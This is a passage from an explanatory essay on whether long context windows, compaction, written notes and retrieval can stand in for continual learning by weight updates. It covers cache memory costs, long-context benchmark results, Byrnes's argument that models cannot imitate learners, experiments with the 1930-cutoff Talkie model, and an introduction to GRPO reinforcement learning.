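Researchers have proposed more exact accounts. Xie and colleagues (2022) treat in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. Imagine that each document has a hidden topic or task $z$. The best prediction then averages over the possibilities:

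$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_z p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}, z)\; p(z\mid x_{\le t})$$

Each example in the context makes some values of $z$ more plausible and others less. On this account, the context mostly identifies a task that pretraining already covered.

The other account, from von Oswald and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues (both 2023), is that attention can itself carry out a form of training. Take a linear regression on pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, such as house sizes and prices, and start from a weight vector $w = 0$. One gradient step on the squared error, with step size $\eta$, gives $w = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for a new house $x_q$ is then

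$$w\cdot x_q = \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

An attention layer without the exponentials computes the same sum if its keys are the $x_i$, its values are the $y_i$ and its query is $x_q$. The layer can therefore fit a line that appeared nowhere in its training data. Amodei saw GPT-2 do roughly this with house prices.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) points out that both accounts describe stylised models of language or of linear regression. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) also lists work that attributes in-context learning to statistical properties of the training data. Researchers therefore have good reasons to expect some in-context learning, but they have no theory of how much a frontier model could learn from six months of a person's email.

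### The cost of remembering everything

The cache is large. For every token, Llama 3 70B stores a key and a value in each of 80 layers, in 8 sets per layer, with 128 numbers in each set and 2 bytes per number:

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes, or 320 KB.}$$

Patel compares the cache's storage per token with that of pretraining. The model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to $70\times10^9 \times 16 / (15\times10^{12}) \approx 0.075$ bits of weights per token. The cache uses about 35 million times as much.

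That ratio compares amounts of storage rather than knowledge. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most 17 bits of information. The model could recompute the rest of the 320 KB from the text, but the cache lets it avoid processing all the text again.

The amount a worker takes in depends on what one counts. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* supposes that a person reads 30,000 tokens of text a day. Over 500 days that makes 15 million tokens and

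$$15\times10^6 \times 320 \text{ KB} = 4.8 \text{ TB}$$

of cache, 34 times the size of the model's own weights. It would fit in a modern server cabinet. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 has about 14 TB of fast memory, so one worker's history would fill a third of it. With ordinary attention, the model would also have to read the whole cache for each token it wrote.

A developer can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, but a cache of one company's history is useful only to that company. The company would have to pay for the cache alone, though many copies of the model working there could share it.

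Reading is only part of a job, so Epoch AI adds 60,000 tokens a day for a worker's thoughts, which brings the total to around 35 million a year. Screen recordings need far more, because at 250 tokens per image and two images a second, a million tokens cover only about half an hour. Six months of video editing at 40 hours a week would take almost 1.9 billion tokens, or 600 TB of cache at Llama's rate. Most of those images would be nearly identical, so a well-designed system would keep far fewer, but video editing is still a much harder case than office work done in text.

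Context windows would have to grow a lot. Epoch AI reported that they were growing thirtyfold a year, citing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepts a million tokens. Growth has since stalled, and the largest windows that *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan et al., 2026) lists for recent models are still about a million tokens. Epoch AI also reports that Google DeepMind decided not to release a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because it cost too much to run. Amodei told Patel that nothing prevents longer contexts from working, and that training on them and storing the caches are engineering problems.

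### Ways to shrink the context

Engineers can shrink the cache by limiting how much most layers store. In Step 3.7 Flash, an open model, three out of four layers attend only to the last 512 tokens. In Qwen 3.6 27B, three out of four layers keep a fixed-size state instead of a growing cache. If three quarters of Llama's layers worked in either of these ways, the 4.8 TB cache would shrink to about 1.2 TB, and storing each number in 8 bits would halve that. Together, these changes would reduce the editor's 600 TB to 75 TB. They cut the memory needed per token by a constant factor, but the cache still grows with every token.

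With sparse attention, the model reads only a small selection of the stored keys and values for each new token. This makes reading faster but normally doesn't save memory, because the system keeps the rest in case they matter for a later token. Patel lists sparse attention and cache compression among the working ideas for memory, and he doesn't think architecture is the main obstacle to continual learning.

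Long contexts remain expensive even with some of these savings. Belcak and colleagues measured the cost of generating a token on rented chips with context windows of 16,000 and 256,000 tokens. The longer window cost 3.6 times as much for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next, even though three quarters of Qwen 3 Coder Next's layers already have fixed-size states.

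Compaction avoids the long context. When the conversation reaches a set length, the model writes a summary of the task so far, and the software starts a new conversation from that summary. Belcak and colleagues tried this on six sets of multi-step tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, with length limits of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. In every setting, accuracy stayed within about six percentage points of the result with the full history. Each model lost more than two points in at most five of 22 settings, and the estimated cost fell by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8.

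They also tried an extreme version in which the model takes a single action, updates its summary and starts again. The table gives the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model and test | Full history | Best compaction setting | New summary after every action | Peak context with full history (median / largest) |
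|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% | 32K / 200K |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2% | 52.8% | 51.8% | 27K / 130K |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 88.8% | 82.4% | 18K / 173K |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6% | 88.8% | 84.3% | 17K / 133K |

The last column limits what we can conclude about months of work. The median task needed no more than 32,000 tokens even with nothing removed, so most of these tasks never built up a long history that could be lost. The summaries also only had to help with the current task, whereas an editor doesn't know in March which of the host's remarks will matter in August.

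Belcak and colleagues accept that compaction loses information. If an agent watches a long series of coin tosses, a short summary can't hold every result, so the agent may be unable to say how the 400th toss landed. They propose keeping the full record on disk and letting the agent search it.

### The codebase and jobs without one

Programming is Amodei's strongest example of context replacing time on the job, since a model can read the code instead of spending months at the company, and users rarely complain that it is a newcomer. He told Patel that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code themselves. Patel replied that few other jobs have such an "external scaffold of memory".

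The software results above give Amodei some support, since models fix most of the issues, starting with an unfamiliar issue and a small context each time. But the repositories in SWE-bench Verified are popular and public, and OpenAI reported in February 2026 that some of the problems were in frontier models' training data. A model pretrained on the code isn't much like a newcomer. Amodei's customers mostly work on private code, so their experience is better evidence, although he has a commercial interest in the product they use.

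Patel also brought up a 2025 study in which experienced developers worked on repositories they already knew. They felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Amodei answered that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself about this, and in February 2026 he put the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20%. The study used older models, so it doesn't show how current ones perform. It is still a reason to be careful with users' impressions, which are also most of the evidence that reading a codebase can replace months on the job.

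A model can also run a codebase, an advantage that Patel's phrase leaves out. If the model has misunderstood something, a failing test may reveal it within minutes. A video editor's project files record which cuts the editor made, but usually not why, and a misjudged cut doesn't produce an error message. In Amodei's plan for the editing job, the system also questions the host and staff, which would recover some of the reasons, but only as far as people can explain their own taste. Epoch AI likewise says the long-context route depends on companies recording more of their work and giving models access to it.

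### What happens as the context fills up

A model that accepts a million tokens may not use them well. Older tests mostly required the model to find a fact hidden in a long text, which the best models now do almost perfectly. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested two other abilities. State tracking means following a long series of changes, such as swaps between cups that hide balls or edits to a code file. Pattern learning means inferring a tendency from many examples. In one task, the model sees a strong chess player's past games and has to predict that player's move in a position the player has never faced.

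Pattern learning is the closest of these to picking up a host's taste. It should get easier as the context grows, because the model has more examples to learn from. Some of the 30 models did improve at first, but then their scores fell. State tracking scores declined steadily, while recall scores stayed fairly constant. As the context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, some models lost as much as 80% of their score on the new tasks.

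Frontier models also struggled when Yen and colleagues gave 512,000 tokens to GPT 5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They were often no better than simple guessing strategies at tracking cups, piles of coins or orders in a market, and many barely beat guessing at forecasting. Market movements are hard for anyone to predict, so forecasting is a harsh test. The state-tracking instructions also told models not to use code, but an agent at work could track the cups with a short program. No such program exists for learning somebody's preferences, so the decline in pattern learning is the more serious problem for the substitution view.

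More reasoning didn't fix the problem. In several families of open models, versions trained to reason at length before answering did worse than their base models. Some reached their token limit while listing every swap. Another, GPT-OSS-120B, inferred from two examples that the answer was always the last number in a row and didn't use the rest of its input. Raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it again to 32,000 didn't.

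Other tests also find declines, though of very different sizes:

- Across 26 models answering questions about documents, the median loss from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens was 10.4 percentage points in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026). One model lost nothing.
- *ATLAS* (2026) followed 26 models up to a million tokens. Some lost only 5 to 15 points after 128,000 tokens, while GLM-4.7 dropped from 30.1 to 5.8.
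- At 128,000 tokens, several frontier models did quite well in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) until the questions became harder, when all their scores collapsed.

Some of the sudden drops may have occurred because the inputs were too long for the model's context window. *ATLAS* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, and Belcak and colleagues list its context window as 200,000 tokens.

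Amodei explained to Patel that developers may train a model on short contexts and then serve it with long ones. The model would then perform worse at lengths that were rare in its training, and developers could fix this by training at those lengths. Patel asked whether using longer examples would mean training on fewer of them for the same computing budget, but the two moved on without settling the question.

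The explanation probably covers part of the decline. But if length alone were the cause, recall should decline too, and Yen and colleagues found that it mostly didn't. They note that developers still judge long-context models mainly by recall tests. Models may therefore have had plenty of practice finding facts in long texts but very little practice learning habits from them. That would help Amodei's case, since developers could supply the missing practice, but nobody has yet shown that this would work over months of real experience.

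### Reading a fact and training on it

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found that in most of their tests, a model did better with information in its context than after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on the same information. This suggests that context is not just a poor substitute for changing the weights. They used invented facts that the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, couldn't already know. In one test it learned that a fictional person, Daphne Barrington, directed a certain film, and then had to name the director from a description. With the whole dataset in its context, the model scored almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on the same statements, it scored almost zero, because it always chose the names it had seen in the answer position during training.

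In-context learning had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in other tests. Lampinen and colleagues built a network of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the words with nonsense. In-context learning beat fine-tuning at reversing statements and at combining two facts to draw a conclusion. It helped very little when the model was given only a category's parent category and had to infer everything that followed. For their largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in context, partly because longer contexts caused interference. Fine-tuning matched in-context learning, and sometimes beat it, when they had a model write out the implications of the facts and trained on those too.

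In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) got a different result with artificial languages. They wrote grammars that generate strings of symbols, showed some of the strings to 18 open models, and tested whether each model gave valid new strings a higher probability than strings with one error. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every model passed 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough examples (512, for instance), while the best model families reached about 0.78 with up to 32 examples in context. Fine-tuning also usually did better when both methods had the same number of examples. The two methods did equally well on languages with altered grammars, but both coped only with the smallest alteration.

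These results are compatible because they come from different tasks. The director and category tasks test whether a model can draw consequences from stated facts, while the grammar tasks test whether it can learn an unstated pattern. A new employee needs to do both. Learning company policies and clients' names is like the first kind of task, and developing a feel for an audience is more like the second. On the second kind, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked better than in-context learning, and Yen and colleagues found that even frontier models learned poorly in context. However, Ghosh and colleagues tested no model above 13 billion parameters, and larger models may learn more from their context.

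They also found that in-context learning was worst when the strings used tokens that the models had barely seen in pretraining. This fits the view that context works best when it points to something the model already partly knows. According to a limit derived in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, when the material fits in the context window, fine-tuning can add no more than the information there that the model fails to use. By that reasoning, a model that used its context better would gain less from fine-tuning.

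### Notes, skill files and retrieval

A model doesn't need to keep all six months in its context at once. As plain text, 15 million tokens take up only about 60 megabytes, and the model can search them as needed. Retrieval software finds stored passages related to the current task and adds them to the context. Developers also write skill files, which are instructions for a recurring kind of task. In other systems, the model writes notes for itself.

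The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that good notes could replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write a few short memories to keep in context, such as a company's preference for German, and fuller documentation to store on disk. If half of a million-token window were reserved for the current task, ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories, would fill the other half in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day, it would last 500 days, and by then a newer model would probably be available to read and shorten the old notes.

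The author thinks the memories models write today are poor because writing them is difficult: a model has to guess what a new copy of itself will need but won't know. The author proposes training this skill directly by giving a model's notes to a new copy, testing the copy on similar and unrelated tasks, and rewarding the model that wrote the notes if the copy does well. The author has sketched this method but hasn't tested it.

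Some evidence supports search. Belcak and colleagues put long documents in files and let models read parts of them with ordinary command-line tools. They tested this on seven sets of questions, comparing it with putting the whole document in the model's context. With the tools, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher, and GPT 5.6 Sol scored 1 to 31 points higher. Some documents reached a million tokens, so part of Opus's largest gain may come from texts that didn't fit in its context window. The amount each model read hardly grew with document length.

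Elaborate memory systems haven't clearly helped when the material is short. *CL-bench* (2026) tests models on tasks that require unfamiliar knowledge from an accompanying text. When the text was removed, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of these tasks. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve methods of learning from context on the tasks and found limited gains over giving the model the full text. The texts average about 10,000 tokens, so these results are weak evidence about a record of several months, which no model could read in full.

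Patel doubts that anyone can learn a new skill from notes. In his example, saxophone students each get one attempt and leave written advice for the next. The single-action experiment has almost exactly this setup, since a fresh copy of the model reads the notes, takes one action, updates the notes and is then discarded. GPT 5.6 Sol still fixed 82% of the software issues this way. But every copy could already program. That skill came from the weights, and the notes only recorded where the work stood. Notes would help Patel's students much less because they can't play at all.

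So notes should work well for a model that already has the skills for a job and lacks only local facts. Video editing is an intermediate case, because the model has learned what a cut is but not what a particular audience enjoys. Epoch AI accepts that text summaries lose this tacit knowledge and suggests storing it as numbers in a trained cache instead, so nobody has to put it into words. Some critics argue that understanding that builds on itself over many steps requires changing the model's weights.

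Notes also cause problems. People may still remember old habits after changing them, but a model can't easily tell that a note is out of date. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes old summaries that override new evidence, and agents that repeat a procedure that worked once in situations where it no longer fits. Condensing the notes can delete a date or identifier that a later task needs. In the 435 works surveyed, researchers paid more attention to storing and retrieving memories than to correcting or removing them.

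Better notes might solve much of this, but *Prosaic Continual Learning* concedes that real gains in intelligence will probably come only when the developer releases a new model. Until then, an AI editor could keep collecting facts about the show, but its underlying ability would stay the same.

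## The argument that deep understanding requires changing the weights

Byrnes thinks better notes can't overcome this limit, because notes only help someone who already understands the ideas in them. In his March 2026 essay, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he argued that a model can't acquire the ability to learn by imitating a learner. In the discussion below the essay, he made the broader claim that a model can't really use a body of new ideas until training has put them into its weights. Some of the evidence is relevant to only one of these claims.

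### Imitating a learner

Byrnes starts from programs that clearly learn. The deep Q network of 2013 learned to play Atari games, and AlphaZero reached expert level at board games by playing against itself. These programs can start from random weights and become experts without an expert to copy, and what they learn late builds on what they learned early. Each has a rule for choosing the next move and a rule that permanently changes the weights so that later moves are better. Byrnes thinks the brain works broadly the same way.

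Suppose a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, is trained to predict each next move of a deep Q network as that network learns the game Breakout over a million steps. The transformer's weights are then fixed, and it plays by itself. Byrnes doesn't expect it to keep improving for another ten million moves until it plays far better than anything it saw in training, though the deep Q network might.

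His reason is that a transformer can represent only some programs. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, and would eventually find the deep Q network, including its rule for changing weights. Training a transformer can only find the setting of its weights that comes closest to that network. To keep improving, the transformer would have to use its activations (the temporary numbers it computes from its input) to reproduce what another network does by changing its weights millions of times. Byrnes thinks training won't find a setting that does this, because running even one large learning algorithm takes a lot of computation and a search would have to try a great many. He says even ambitious searches in the literature choose among options that take about 100 bits to specify, far fewer than the source code of a learning algorithm contains.

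He concludes that the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm produces after millions of steps is to run those steps, with code that changes the weights. This means that a model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory. It can't imitate how Joe changes during the month, at least not well enough to imitate someone who spends years building a field that is missing from the training data.

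Byrnes thinks a sealed data center of human geniuses would create new sciences over a hundred years, and that language models with fixed weights would not. He allows that future models might match the people for a minute, since people learn very little in a minute. He doesn't conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence. He also leaves open how much of a frontier model's ability still comes from imitation after reinforcement learning, and whether someone could build a continual learner by repeatedly retraining a language model.

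One reader objected that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule out a model doing eight hours of programming in unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that a person who had spent a century reading two billion lines of code, day and night, could do such a job without learning anything new. That may be true, but it makes his claim hard to test, because after any success someone can say the model only recombined what it knew. A fair test has to establish beforehand which concepts the model lacks.

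### A model that has never seen a matrix

In Byrnes's thought experiment, someone trains a model on data without any linear algebra or anything derived from it, then puts linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer tricky questions that the books don't cover, or develop the subject further.

The difficulty is that the concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$, for example, is a nonzero vector $v$ that $M$ only stretches, shrinks or flips:

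$$Mv = \lambda v$$

This makes no sense to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is or how it multiplies a vector. The usual textbook method for finding $\lambda$ is to solve $\det(M-\lambda I)=0$, which also requires knowing about determinants and the identity matrix. For a newcomer, most sentences in the book relate one unknown thing to another, and Byrnes calls them "gobbledygook".

A person gets past this by studying for weeks. Her brain changes as she works, so a sentence that meant nothing at first becomes clear and helps her understand the next one. Byrnes adds that sending her notes back in time wouldn't help her earlier self much, who would still have to do the learning.

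A model has less opportunity to build up an understanding in stages. In one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token, information moves up through the layers and forward through the text, but never back down. If $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big).$$

Whatever layer 7 works out at token 12 can affect token 72 only from layer 8 upwards. If the model needs twenty layers to form an idea of a matrix from the textbook, it can only start on anything that depends on matrices above layer 20. Suppose that each new concept needs $c_j$ layers on top of the previous one. A chain of $k$ concepts then fits in a model with $L$ layers only if

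$$c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_k \le L.$$

If each concept took 15 layers to work out (an invented figure), an 80-layer model could work out at most five. A longer textbook gives each layer more information to use but doesn't add layers. An ordinary model avoids the problem because training has already stored the meanings of these words in its weights, so it doesn't have to work them out from definitions.

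Byrnes's argument depends on a new concept taking many layers compared with the depth of the subject. Nobody knows how many it takes, and Byrnes gives no measurement. Also, each layer works on every token at once, so a model can make progress on several concepts in parallel.

### Reasoning in writing

One reader who debated this with Byrnes accepted the limit on a single pass but argued that written reasoning removes it. Each token a model generates is computed from the output of its last layer and fed back into its first. When a model with $L$ layers generates $T$ tokens, the longest chain of computation is therefore up to $TL$ layers instead of $L$. For an 80-layer model generating 10,000 tokens, that is up to 800,000 layers.

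The model could use those tokens to write itself an explanation of matrices. Its early layers would process the explanation, and the cache might hold a compact representation of the idea at the final full stop. The model could use that representation when processing later tokens, much as it uses knowledge in its weights. The reader sees no great difference in principle between the two, because both are stored numbers that affect the next token.

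The same reader agreed that today's models are bad at this, and doubted that pretraining alone would produce the ability. Reinforcement learning might produce it by teaching a model to write analogies that suit it, try several explanations, and look for another when one isn't working. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes a reward that could encourage this by penalising long memories, so that the model has to compress them. The author expects the reward to improve both how the model writes its memories and how well it understands them. One risk is that the memories would become so dense that people could hardly read them.

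Byrnes answered that the model's notes are just more text for it to read, like the textbooks. Its weights stay the same, so each time it produces a token, it has one pass to make sense of the books and its notes. The books already contain good explanations of matrices. He doesn't believe that any text could explain eigenvectors within one pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. His prediction would be the same even if the model had the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped to create the subject in the nineteenth century.

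Passing results through text also loses information. A Llama 3 token carries at most about 17 bits, so the early layers receive very little of what the last layer computed. The 2013 version of the deep Q network had roughly 680,000 weights, or about 22 million bits at 32 bits each. Writing them out would take 1.3 million tokens after every update, so no language model will imitate that network's learning by storing its weights as text.

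Written reasoning may be able to replace some changes to the weights, but how far it can do so depends on how much of a skill can be explained in words. For example, one of the best tricks in Breakout is to tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. One sentence is enough to explain the trick, but it doesn't teach anyone to hit the ball.

Byrnes's answer also assumes that a useful next token requires an understanding of the whole chain of concepts, but much of mathematics doesn't work that way. To multiply two matrices, a model only needs the rule for one entry at a time, and it can write down each result before moving on. Byrnes accepts that a model can follow rules without understanding them, just as it could simulate a computer step by step. But proofs also consist of small steps, and it's unclear how many of them need a deep grasp of the subject. Choosing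 a promising approach is harder to break into small steps, and inventing a useful definition is harder still. So his case looks stronger for inventing concepts than for using them.

Another reader asked what would happen if engineers changed the network so that the first layer could see the last layer's vector for the previous token directly, without going through text. Even if the first layer's weights still didn't understand the new concepts, as a sceptic could object, they might only need to contain a rule for learning, while the understanding built up in the changing state.

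Such a state could be large. One forum commenter priced it using Nvidia's GB300 chip, which reads 8 terabytes of memory a second and costs about \$3.40 an hour. For \$10 per million tokens, the chip could read this much at every token:

$$\frac{(10/3.40)\times 3{,}600 \text{ s}\times 8 \text{ TB/s}}{10^6} \approx 85 \text{ GB}$$

That is as much memory as the weights of a smaller language model. The commenter thinks the missing piece is a training method that would make the state accumulate skills. Byrnes agrees that such a network could imitate a learner in principle, but he expects that training would never find the right weights and that the imitation would be orders of magnitude slower than the original.

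### Networks trained to learn

Researchers have tried to train this ability directly, which is called meta-learning. An outer training process adjusts the weights $\theta$ across many tasks, but within a task only the record of what has happened so far changes:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{tasks}}\sum_t \ell\big(f_\theta(\text{history}_t),\,\text{target}_t\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the error in the network's output. If the training works, the trained network does better as the history grows, even though $\theta$ no longer changes.

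Laskin and colleagues introduced algorithm distillation in 2022. It trains a model on records of reinforcement learning agents getting better at tasks, and the model learns to predict each agent's next action. The hope is that the model learns how agents improve. Critics objected that the training and test tasks were too simple and too alike to show this. *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* later scrambled the observations and relabelled the actions at random during training, and reported that its model could then learn control tasks quite different from those it was trained on.

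Byrnes's main objection to this work is that an imitator that has watched its teacher become good can copy the good play. He compares this to watching a friend take an hour to beat a video game boss, then beating it in five minutes with the same strategy. To rule this out, he suggests ending the records well before the teacher reaches its best and checking whether the imitator then outperforms everything in them. A reader thought a graph in the later paper already showed this, but then agreed that it didn't, because the imitator had probably trained on later and better play than the graph included. Byrnes found no case in which an imitator discovered a strategy its teacher had never used, but he dismisses the whole subfield after reading only a handful of papers.

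Two other examples are harder for him to dismiss. The first, OmniRL, is a network trained on huge numbers of randomly generated decision problems. According to the same reader, it adapts to standard tasks it has never seen, and its scores rise with experience. But it doesn't beat a decent agent trained directly on the task, and it works only when the observations and actions come from a fixed list.

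The other example is a small informal experiment by a reader who trained a recurrent network to imitate UCB, an algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. After $t$ plays, UCB in its usual form picks the machine $a$ with the highest value of

$$\bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the machine's average payout so far and $n_a$ is how often the algorithm has tried it. The second term favours machines it has rarely tried. The network trained on runs of 50 plays, and the reader reports that it kept learning successfully up to the hundredth.

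So an imitator can continue a learning process for longer than any example it was given, which contradicts the title of Byrnes's essay, taken literally. But UCB only has to store two numbers for each machine, while a deep Q network stores what it learns in hundreds of thousands of weights. The experiment doesn't refute his argument about large learners, and nobody in the discussion pointed to an imitator that keeps improving at something as complex as an Atari game without copying better play.

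### A model from 1930

Models trained only on old text come closest to Byrnes's thought experiment. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Talkie can't be used to test the linear algebra case, because mathematicians already knew about matrices by then. But its training text predates digital computers, so the researchers tested whether it could learn to program in Python.

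They used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the context as examples. They compared historical models of several sizes with modern twins, which had the same design but were trained on web text that included code. A model got credit for a problem if any of its 100 attempts was right. The historical models did far worse, although they improved slowly with scale. All their correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the most interesting one, Talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

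We'd expect this result if Byrnes's claim about context were right, but it's a weak test of the claim. The models saw a few examples instead of a textbook, and they hadn't been trained with reinforcement learning to study by writing notes, which is central to the reply. Their training text was also poor. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same computing power, training on old texts transcribed by conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Bad text probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, since Talkie came close to its twin on basic language and number tasks.

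Talkie did much better at programming after further training changed its weights. *talkie-1930-coder* is a version fine-tuned on 100,000 recorded attempts at software tasks. In five runs on 446 issues from SWE-bench Verified, it fixed between 16 and 23 per run, an average of 4.48%. Its web-trained twin scored 5.75% after the same kind of fine-tuning, or about six more issues, according to *talkie-web-coder*, a page on the site of the model-hosting company Featherless, though the twin may not have had the same amount of extra training. Both scores are very low by current standards, but they suggest that a model that starts without any modern concepts can nearly catch up with its twin once its weights can change.

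That result favours Byrnes, but the fine-tuned model had 100,000 worked examples and the original had a few short functions. The difference in results could come from the amount of material as much as from where each model stored what it learned.

The tests with invented facts and grammars described in the previous section don't settle this either. None of them required a long series of concepts, each defined using the ones before it, so they didn't measure the limit that Byrnes describes.

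### How to run the experiment

Byrnes says nobody has tried the linear algebra experiment. One difficulty is making sure the model lacks the concept. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that removing documents relevant to a fact from the training data made models less likely to learn it, but didn't always stop them. Linear algebra would be much harder to remove than a fact, because it appears in physics, statistics and computer graphics, often under other names.

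A cutoff date is simpler, but it also lets some later information through. Talkie can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though its training data was filtered for anachronisms. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks using 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. It measures how well historical models predict text about each event and whether they can recall the event. Prediction gets worse around the cutoff, as it should. A correct answer about a later event suggests a leak, but a wrong answer doesn't rule one out, because models can fail to recall information that was in their training data.

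Alan Turing's 1936 work on computability would be a good subject for a model with Talkie's cutoff, because it introduced new concepts that build on each other and later textbooks explain them well. Researchers could first use reinforcement learning to teach the model to study textbooks and take notes on subjects from before 1931. They could then give one copy the computability textbooks in its context, with unlimited room for notes, and fine-tune another copy on the same books. Both copies would answer questions that the books don't cover, sorted by how many new concepts each answer builds on.

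If Byrnes is right, the copy with the books in its context should fail on questions beyond a certain depth, however many notes it writes, while the fine-tuned copy should answer deeper ones. If written reasoning can substitute for changing the weights, more notes should let the model answer deeper questions. Both copies might also fail, which would mean that a few textbooks are too little data for either method. Comparing models with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers would test the argument about serial steps more directly, since models with more layers should handle longer chains of concepts.

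Talkie is probably too weak for this. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a successor at the level of GPT-3. They estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT.

### How much new understanding work requires

The reader who defended written reasoning also argued that even if models could never master a new subject as deep as linear algebra from context, they might not need to in order to automate AI research. The training data already contains the well-developed concepts of statistics, deep learning and performance engineering, and the reader thinks many improvements to AI need little beyond these. Automated researchers could then develop a better learning method, which is the route Kokotajlo expects. The reader also pointed out that human progress in linear algebra was slow and messy and came mostly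 from a handful of important contributions, so an inefficient process might be good enough.

Byrnes points to signs that models do badly outside familiar concepts. Some people doing very original work report that models get confused and fall back on standard ideas, and in his view mathematicians broadly agreed in early 2026 that models hadn't produced useful new ways of thinking about a problem. He also says that models fail more often in unusual private codebases, which doesn't fit well with what Amodei hears from programmers. These signs are mostly impressions, but they concern the kind of work where his argument predicts trouble. He also cites the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on pretraining data. This is weak evidence, because companies would still buy data if learning from context worked but cost more.

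Byrnes's argument applies much less to Patel's video editor. A host's taste may be hard to put into words, but learning it doesn't require anything like a new branch of mathematics. Most jobs probably resemble the editor's, so even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra, models could still do most economically valuable work. His argument is a stronger objection to the strong form of the substitution view, in which a country of geniuses makes discoveries for years. Even then, the data center wouldn't be sealed for a century, because developers keep releasing new models and can train each one on what the last one found. A model with fixed weights would only have to cope with the new ideas that appear between releases.

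## Reinforcement learning across many tasks, and how far it generalises

Between releases, developers train their models with reinforcement learning on a growing range of tasks. Supporters of the substitution view hope that enough of this training will make a model a general problem-solver that could learn an unfamiliar job within a session. Whether this works depends on what models can learn from the training and how far it carries over to other tasks.

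### Learning from a group of attempts

A common method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The training program takes a question $q$ and samples a group of $G$ attempts, $o_1,\dots,o_G$, from the model. A grader gives each attempt a score $r_i$, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program then compares each score with the group average to get the attempt's advantage:

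$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. Without some refinements, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o_i \mid q).$$

This resembles the pretraining update, except that the model trains on its own attempts instead of human text, and $A_i$ sets the direction and strength of each change. The full method also limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and penalises the model for diverging from an earlier copy of itself.

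Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a correct solution with an unnecessary detour makes that detour more likely. Training needs many more attempts to separate the useful steps from the useless ones.

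*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO, without showing it any human solutions during this training. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, and software checked the answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches.

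### Why some attempts have to succeed

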